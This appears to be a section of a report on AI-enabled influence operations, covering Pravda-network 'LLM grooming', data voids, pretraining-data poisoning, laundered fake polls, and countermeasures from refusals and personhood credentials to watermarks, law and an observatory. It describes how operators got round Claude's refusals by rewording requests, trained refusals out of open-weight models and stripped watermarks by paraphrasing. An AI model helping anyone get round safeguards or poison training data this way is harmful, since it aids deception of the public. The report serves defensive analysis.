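The Pravda network seems to have been built for both routes. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 as a system of over 190 websites that spread pro-Russian material in many languages. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later counted up to 23,000 a day, according to Pulse Z. DW reports that some of the network's pages had only about 1,000 visitors a month, so the articles were probably intended for language models, a suspected tactic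 that researchers call "LLM grooming".

Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claim 33% of the time. They debunked it in 48% of answers, and the rest were inconclusive, according to The Decoder.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, reached a very different figure. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions from two countries, repeating each question four times in each country, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers, but only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

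The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that appeared in Pravda stories and hardly anywhere else. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that warned readers about the claim.

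Obscure questions can't explain the whole gap. Ten of the study's 13 questions were narrow, and five of those came from NewsGuard. Even if all 21 bad answers were replies to the ten narrow questions, the rate for them would be 21 out of 320, or about 7%. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the choice of chatbots, the wording of the questions or the way each team scored the answers. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users get bad answers, because few people ask chatbots about topics as obscure as invented laboratories in Armenia.

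Data voids and grooming also overlap more than the study's title implies. A network can find or invent a subject that nobody else covers, then fill the gap with its own articles. Lawfare describes how stories from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 reached chatbots in roughly this way, after fringe outlets had repeated the stories' unusual terms across the web. The study's low numbers are still good evidence that volume alone doesn't get a claim into chatbots' answers on subjects that reliable outlets cover well.

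Later work has examined how propaganda can reach AI models through their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the Pravda network in Common Crawl and got a major open-weight model to reproduce some of it almost word for word. This shows that the text got through the filters, but not that the model would repeat it in response to an ordinary question. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted text in training data and found that it affected the resulting models at every scale they tested. Some developers already take the risk seriously. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network from the model's training data.

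Respectable websites can spread the material further. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and the Finnish group CheckFirst found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, which users write to correct misleading posts. Operators can now fill sites like the network's with machine-written articles. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 websites from one AI-driven campaign and found leaked instructions to the model on 50 of them, including a reminder to talk about Putin positively.

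The best recent measurement of the search route concerns Wedgewood's invented polls. For *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), Innovating for the Public Good collected 151,872 answers about 63 American midterm races from seven AI and search services between July and October. Wedgewood's figures appeared in 869 of them, or about 0.6%, and in only 15 of the races. In a sample of 122 answers about the Georgia races, 34 presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest one available, and none of those reviewed questioned the pollster.

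No answer cited Wedgewood's own website. The chatbots took the numbers from sites that collect polls, such as 270toWin, and repeated the mistake human editors had already made. This source laundering took very little effort. Wedgewood needed only a few numbers on a subject where new numbers are scarce and a respected site to list them, rather than millions of published articles.

### Doubting people who exist

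A campaign that convinces nobody of its claims may still convince people that they can't trust what they read. Experiments support something close to this. *Priming and Fake News* (Van Duyn and Collier, 2019) found that tweets by public figures about fake news were enough, without a false story, to make the Americans who saw them trust the media less and become worse at recognising real news. *LLMs grooming or data voids* cites further research in which alarm about disinformation increased support for repressive policies. None of these experiments was about AI agents, but constant reports of fake accounts could plausibly have similar effects.

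People's suspicion of bots can also depend on whether they agree with an account. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (2021), Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts belonged to humans or bots. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts as more bot-like when they disagreed with the account's opinions. Someone in Port Ellery who hates the bypass will therefore tend to suspect its supporters, and may trust an agent that opposes it.

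Even an unbiased sceptic would be bad at filtering out agents' comments. In the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, human readers were right about 54% of the tweets they saw once the researchers had fine-tuned the models. If a resident with that accuracy read 100 comments, ten of them by agents, and ignored every one that seemed fake, the resident would ignore about 41 of the 90 real neighbours and five of the ten agents. Agents' share of the remaining comments would fall only from 10% to about 9%.

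False accusations can benefit the accuser. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno) describes survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, which found that politicians could win back support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. This worked against written reports but not against video. Calling critics bots is a similar tactic, though the accuser sometimes believes it.

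Accusations of fake participation are hard to settle, as a dispute over a European Union consultation on tobacco and vape taxes shows. The writer Rutger Bregman described citizens among the 18,480 respondents as "corporate sock puppets". A columnist in The Critic answered that the taxes would affect tens of millions of people, and that an earlier consultation on changing the clocks had drawn 4.6 million responses. Real vapers who replied have no easy way to prove that they are real people. The British case makes Bregman's suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence about these respondents.

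Editors face the same problem with unknown writers. Mina describes how a column by "Ervin B. Hoskins", one of the journalists Iranian operators invented, reached the Port St. Joe Star in Florida. It came through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied the paper for years, so the publisher didn't check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Extra checks like this also burden honest freelancers, especially those without contacts or many publications.

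Harassment could push people out of public debate more directly. An operator with two hundred agents could send a councillor abuse all day in two hundred different voices. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to harass politicians, journalists and dissidents in this way. Some of this already happens. The operators behind the invented journalists posted series of hostile replies to Iran International, and MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh's past before attacking him. Being identified is far more dangerous for a dissident than being insulted, and Mina also points to operators linked to Iran's security services who used AI to work out who was behind anonymous accounts.

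Harassment by people silences some of those who see it. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided against posting something after seeing someone else harassed. No comparable figure exists for harassment by agents. The effect might be weaker if targets knew that a machine was writing, or it might be stronger because a machine can keep going longer than a person would.

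Some people may leave open forums and talk only in private groups where they know everyone, which would be sensible if the forums are full of strangers. But people move to private chats for many reasons, including convenience, and there is no good evidence that fear of bots is a major one. Agents can also get into large private groups, where researchers can't easily see what happens.

### The case that the fears are overblown

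Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people were worrying too much about generative AI and misinformation. They answered three common fears:

- **More misinformation:** The web already holds far more than anyone reads. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot tend to go looking for it, so extra supply mostly goes unread.
- **Better misinformation:** Producers could already make convincing fakes, and usually didn't bother, because cruder material did the job.
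- **Personalised misinformation:** Operators still have to get a tailored message in front of the right person, and there was little evidence that tailoring made political messages much more persuasive.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), written after the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay again found that fears of large effects on voters were exaggerated. Much of what has happened since supports them. Tailoring messages added little in the largest experiments, and most exposed campaigns reached few people. Alarm can also damage trust and make the operators look more effective than they are. *LLMs grooming or data voids* notes that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

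The 2023 argument considers the three fears separately and is mainly about content. An agent that runs an account supplies content, answers replies and adds an apparent supporter at the same time. Demand for misinformation limits how many people will visit a false news site, but it has much less effect on what residents see in a group they joined to read about tide times. Evidence that extra articles go unread therefore doesn't settle what effect two hundred agents patiently posing as neighbours would have.

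Demand also doesn't matter when the target is a count. The British bots didn't need readers, and Wedgewood only had to appear in a table. The sceptics' argument is weakest here, although they can fairly answer that neither case depended on generative AI, since a script and a made-up spreadsheet were enough.

A large supply of messages, conversation with users and apparent agreement could plausibly have more effect together than separately, but experiments so far have mostly tested them one by one. A proper test would need to place a hidden swarm of AI agents in a real community for months and compare that community with similar ones left alone. Few universities are likely to approve such a test after the reaction to the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit.

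## Countermeasures and their limits

Defenders cannot wait for such a test, and they can already act when an operator asks a model for text, opens accounts, publishes or gets paid. Most of the evidence is about what each measure blocks, rather than whether people are deceived less as a result.

### Refusals and bans by AI companies

An AI company often gets the first chance to stop a campaign because its model can refuse to help. According to Anthropic, Claude refused the Bangui operator's most aggressive request, which was to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then switched to accusations from anonymous sources. When Claude flagged that the scoring system for the radio station's staff rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores.

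Rewording a refused request works because most requests in an influence operation look ordinary. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political tweets and shop promotions. A model that refused every request for 50 cheerful tweets would also block honest businesses and campaigners.

Monitoring can catch some of what refusals miss, because the company can compare many sessions, notice that the same person keeps asking for fake residents, and ban the account. Bans slow operators down and can stop a campaign early, as with LKM. But the Bangladeshi operator had many accounts. Anthropic expects that person to try again and has built detectors that look for the operation's habits, which are harder to change than an email address.

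A ban also leaves the operator's websites and social media accounts untouched, so companies have to tell each other what they find. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about users who had returned to OpenAI's service despite earlier enforcement.

None of this applies to an open-weight model running on a private machine. Its developer can train it to refuse, but users can train the refusals away, as the developers behind the Chinese, Iranian and Israeli agents reportedly did. Stricter safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore push careful operators towards models that nobody monitors. But many operators kept using ChatGPT and Claude when free alternatives existed, presumably because the hosted models were better or easier to use. Refusals and bans still inconvenience those operators, and monitoring exposes them.

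### Making accounts more expensive

Generating text costs almost nothing, so platforms may do better to raise the price of accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees. At $1 a month per account, a campaign with 1,000 personas would pay $1,000 a month for accounts, compared with $75 for text from a simple pipeline.

The same fee would add only $200 a month to the cost of the Port Ellery campaign, which a construction firm would hardly notice. Every honest user would also have to pay, including people without a bank card. A fee discourages large, cheap campaigns much more than small, well-funded ones. To stop two hundred invented residents, the town's forum would need a limit that a campaign cannot easily pay to get around.

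### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that lets its holder prove to a website that they are a person, without revealing which person. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. Their system must ensure that each issuer gives a person at most one credential and that nobody can link what the holder does on one site to what they do on another.

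For a resident of Port Ellery, it could work like this:

1. The resident applies to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks something that software cannot fake from a distance, for example by asking the resident to appear in person, and confirms that it has not already given them a credential.
2. The resident stores the credential on their phone.
3. When the resident joins the town forum, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
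4. The forum receives a pseudonym for the resident. It stays the same whenever they return, but every other site receives a different one.
5. The forum allows one verified account per pseudonym. If it bans the resident, they cannot use the same credential to open another account.

The issuer and the forum could not identify the resident's account even if they pooled their records. The system relies on AI's inability to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

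The consultant could still use their own credential to run Martin, but would need other people's credentials for the remaining 199 agents. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single institution decides who can take part online. But if the forum accepted credentials from five issuers, and one person could get a credential from each, 40 people could supply the credentials for all 200 accounts.

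People might rent their credentials to the consultant, since a credential proves that a person obtained it, not that the same person writes the posts. At a hypothetical price of $5 a month each, two hundred credentials would cost $1,000 a month. Vendors already sell phone verifications by the thousand, so a market in credentials seems likely. Owners would take a risk, though, because a ban could lock them out of the forum too. The consultant could also steal credentials, or recruit real supporters to post centrally written messages from their own verified accounts.

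A more serious problem with requiring verification is that it excludes real people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification. A forum that admitted only verified people would silence some real residents to keep out invented ones. It could instead let everyone post and mark the verified accounts, but readers might then ignore the unmarked ones, including that of a new resident who has good reasons to oppose a bypass.

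Anonymity would depend on people trusting the system as well as on the mathematics. A dissident would have to believe that the government office cannot trace the credential, and a hostile government could refuse to issue one. Adler and colleagues say that free expression, equal access, checks on issuers' power and resistance to attack all need careful management. They also warn that institutions without a private option might turn to systems that tie everything people do online to their legal names, which would be far worse for the dissident.

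The cryptography behind personhood credentials has a long history, and British Columbia already has a related credential. But Adler and colleagues base their case on the design and do not test whether credentials reduce influence operations on a real platform. The proposal makes most sense where the number of people taking part matters and participants expect some checks, such as in public consultations and online polls, and less sense as a requirement for joining ordinary conversation.

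### Why a missing mark proves nothing

Other measures mark the content instead of checking the author. A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the words that could come next into favoured and unfavoured ones, and the model picks favoured words slightly more often. Someone with the key can then check a text for the watermark by counting its favoured words.

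Suppose an unmarked text contains 50% favoured words on average and the watermark raises this to 75%. A watermarked 200-word article would have about 150 favoured words instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A watermarked 20-word comment would have about 15 instead of 10, but one human comment in 50 would reach 15 by chance. Most of what Martin posts is too short for this kind of watermark to be reliable.

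An operator can remove a watermark by having another model reword the text. *VOW* (2026) tested several watermarking schemes and found that none remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the opposite attack, in which someone forges a watermark in human writing to make it look machine-made. A watermark that survives heavy editing makes this easier, because an attacker can change what a marked text says without losing the mark.

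AI companies have little commercial reason to watermark text. OpenAI reportedly decided against watermarking ChatGPT's output in 2024, partly because it might lose users (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, *AI Watermarking*, 2026).

Signed provenance is mainly useful for images, audio and video. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or image generator attaches a record of where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. A cryptographic signature reveals any later tampering with the record. But anyone can discard the record by taking a screenshot, and uploading a file usually removes it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a record as evidence when it is present, but its absence doesn't show anything about the file. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) adds that the approach assumes people are not trying to defeat it. Covert operators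 do try to defeat it.

Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content even when it carries a mark identifying it. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded marked output from popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. The team also had experts look for deepfakes among existing posts on sensitive subjects. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views, and the platforms had labelled only 33% of them.

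If a platform labels a third of its AI images, readers learn very little from the lack of a label. Suppose 20 of every 100 images in a feed are AI-made and the platform correctly labels seven of them. Of the 93 unlabelled images, 13 are still AI-made, so the chance that an image is artificial falls only from 20% to 14% if it has no label. Labels may also do some harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels made people doubt true claims and believe misleading content that had no label.

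Signatures are more useful to people who want others to know a work is theirs. Port Ellery's council could sign a video of its public meeting, and residents could check that a copy came from the council if its signature record was intact. The signature would not show that what the councillors said was true, and it would not stop someone from posting comments under the video as two hundred invented people.

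### Removal, ranking and outside scrutiny

Platforms can remove the accounts, but Meta writes that "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." Russia's Doppelganger campaign suddenly stopped on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned in March, targeting Hungary before its election, while the organisations behind it set up several smaller campaigns.

Removing accounts and pages seems to keep such campaigns small. One offshoot had 14 accounts and seven pages, and the pages had about 1,300 followers. But this evidence comes from the company that removed them, and the campaign continued on other platforms.

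Removal is also a blunt response to uncertain evidence. When a platform only suspects an account, it can instead give that account's likes less weight when it ranks posts, which is one way to do what Schroeder and colleagues call discounting synthetic engagement. Suppose Martin's post gets 30 likes from accounts that the platform considers 80% likely to be fake and ten from accounts it considers 10% likely to be fake. If each like counts in proportion to the chance that it is real, the post's score is:

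(30 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.9) = 15

Without the discount, the score would be 40. A resident whom the platform wrongly suspects loses some influence over the ranking but keeps their account. But they may never learn of the discount, in which case they cannot object to it. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to promptly disclose when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour and to have a process for correcting mistakes.

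Discounting fake likes depends on detecting them and affects only what the ranking system shows. In a small group where neighbours read everything, the comments would be just as visible. The evidence is also indirect. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network with 13,835 AI agents and found that ranking verified news higher may work better than adding more of it. This suggests that changing the ranking can have a strong effect, but the study did not test fake likes or involve human users.

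Platforms have a financial reason not to act against fake accounts, which inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore call for audited figures on bot traffic and would cut non-compliant platforms off from advertising markets or app stores. They acknowledge that governments could apply such measures selectively to punish platforms they dislike.

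Independent researchers could check the companies' claims if they had access to more than public posts. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Login records and private messages are sensitive, so researchers may have to analyze them inside a secure system and leave the data there. Access could reveal how many campaigns a platform missed, but it will not stop a campaign on the day it starts.

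### Going after the sellers

An operator who loses a few hundred accounts can buy more. The seller may be easier to find than the operator, and shutting down one seller affects all of its customers. Some fake profiles in the network from France and Spain appear to have come from account farms, and the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan were probably being kept for future sale.

Anthropic named LKM Company and BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. Publicity may hurt a company that also wants ordinary clients, and a government can fine or prosecute a firm within its borders. Publicity is less effective against a contractor whose main customer is its own state. Meta publicly linked the Social Design Agency, a Russian company, to Doppelganger in 2022 and was still removing the agency's networks in 2026.

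Meta reports that sellers of surveillance software have returned under new names and through subsidiaries after sanctions or lawsuits. Influence-for-hire firms could presumably do the same, since they need even less equipment.

Action against sellers will have no lasting effect unless it also targets buyers. Schroeder and colleagues want the rules to cover political parties, campaigns, officeholders and their contractors. This is the hardest part politically, because some of the people who would have to pass such rules are buyers themselves.

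### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws now require AI companies or platforms to mark content or reduce risks, but few of them directly affect someone who runs fake accounts from another country.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it mainly binds | Does it bind a covert foreign operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026, with marking by older systems required since 2 December | Providers and professional users of AI | Yes on paper, if the output is used in the EU |
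| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Online services, with the strictest duties for the largest platforms | No, it works through the platforms |
| China's labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | AI services and platforms in China | Rarely, if the operator works outside China |
| US federal law | No general duty to label AI content | People who work for foreign principals, and foreigners who spend money on elections | In some cases |
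| California's AI Transparency Act | In force | Providers of AI tools for images, audio and video | No, and it does not cover text |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out transparency duties, comes closest to banning a swarm of AI agents. The EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 but left these duties in place, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated text, images, audio and video. Professional users must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

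If Port Ellery were in the EU, the consultant would be a professional user because the work is paid. Posts about a public road would probably need labels, and Martin would have to tell his neighbours that he is an AI. Using an open-weight model would not remove these duties. According to William Fry's *Part 1*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, open-source systems remain fully subject to Article 50.

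Under Article 50, text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed its substance or an editor controls it. This exemption protects newspapers that use AI, but the MEK-linked network's review committee might also claim it. To do so, a covert operator would have to identify the reviewers or whoever took legal responsibility for the text, which would end the secrecy. The law doesn't cover personal use, so an unpaid supporter of the bypass who worked from home and invented ten residents would probably break the forum's rules but not Article 50.

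Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They are a real threat to an advertising agency in France such as LKM, which has an address and a business to lose, but they mean little to an official at a propaganda institute in Mashhad. In both cases, the authorities first have to find out who is responsible, and the threat of a fine will not persuade an operator who already hides a sponsor to add a label.

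The Digital Services Act instead puts pressure on platforms that the EU can reach. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the law lists labelling deepfakes as a possible measure but does not require it. This flexibility lets a platform target fake accounts, which is more important against a swarm, but it also makes it hard to show that a platform has done too little.

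China's rules require both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content, including text. They apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little about a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs in Tel Aviv.

Fábrega and colleagues studied 43 mostly American bills and laws on marking AI content, dating from 2022 to the start of 2025. Only seven had become law. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that California now requires hidden marks in AI-made images, audio and video, but this would not affect a campaign of written comments. Older federal laws fit covert campaigns better. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register, and election law bars foreigners from spending money to influence American votes. Prosecutors still need to identify a defendant and get that person into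 court.

### The closure of American government units

Since early 2025, the United States has cut back the offices that tracked foreign influence:

- In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Bondi also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.
- The same month, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave.
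- In April, the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the office of censoring Americans.
- In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced the break-up of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject, and the transfer of its main functions to other teams.

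Nobody has measured how much these closures helped foreign operators. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran’s Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here’s How to Push Back* that the United States is poorly prepared for influence campaigns. Her main example is Iran's open mockery of the American government, which sanctions and exposure were never designed to stop. The article is therefore better evidence that the United States is poorly prepared for open propaganda than that its work against covert campaigns has suffered.

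A central government unit can combine intercepted communications with evidence from several companies, which no platform can do alone. Without one, Americans depend more on companies that choose which cases to publish, and on foreign agencies such as France's VIGINUM. The United States retains some capacity to detect these operations, since officials told The New York Times about AI agents built in Iran, China and Israel.

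### An observatory and labelled replies

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, civil society groups and international institutions that would not belong to any one government. Members would agree on common standards of evidence and share limited data in a way that protects users' privacy. Approved researchers could analyse the data in a controlled setting, and journalists and whistleblowers could contribute what they knew. For serious cross-border incidents, an impartial international team would check the claims and publish a report. The observatory would not punish anyone, but regulators could use its reports to justify fines or sanctions.

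Such a body could answer some of the questions that separate investigations leave open. If Meta and The New York Times both shared account names, it could determine whether they had described the same Iranian network. It could also compare the campaigns each company had found to estimate how many all of them had missed.

But the observatory would need funding, companies would have to share embarrassing data with it, and governments would try to influence which cases it investigated. Publishing detailed evidence could also teach operators which mistakes to avoid. A modest version, with a common format for reports and a shared list of accounts confirmed to be part of influence operations, would avoid some of these problems and seems achievable sooner.

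Schroeder and colleagues also consider using AI to respond to manipulation. Defensive agents would publish messages only after investigators had verified a campaign, and each message would have a clear label stating who was behind it. In Port Ellery, an agent might tell the harbour group that the platform had traced two hundred of the bypass's apparent supporters to one operator. This would correct the false count without taking a side on the road.

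There is little evidence that replies from defensive AI agents work. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) reports that carefully refined AI messages weakened pro-Russian narratives more than a basic model's replies did, but only in a simulated experiment. Defensive agents are also at a disadvantage because they cannot pose as neighbours without deceiving people. If they posted more to compensate, they would bury real residents' posts under more machine-written text.

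The greater danger is that a government would control them. It could call a genuine protest a foreign swarm, suppress it and fill the discussion with official messages. Schroeder and colleagues call this countermeasure perhaps the most dangerous of theirs, and would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation and clear labels on every message.

Even these conditions may not be enough. They would work best in countries with strong courts and a free press, where a government is least likely to abuse the tool. Elsewhere, the government might appoint the overseers itself. The Malaysian election platform was also taken for a defence against disinformation, but a government that bought it for that purpose would also have acquired a thousand fake accounts.
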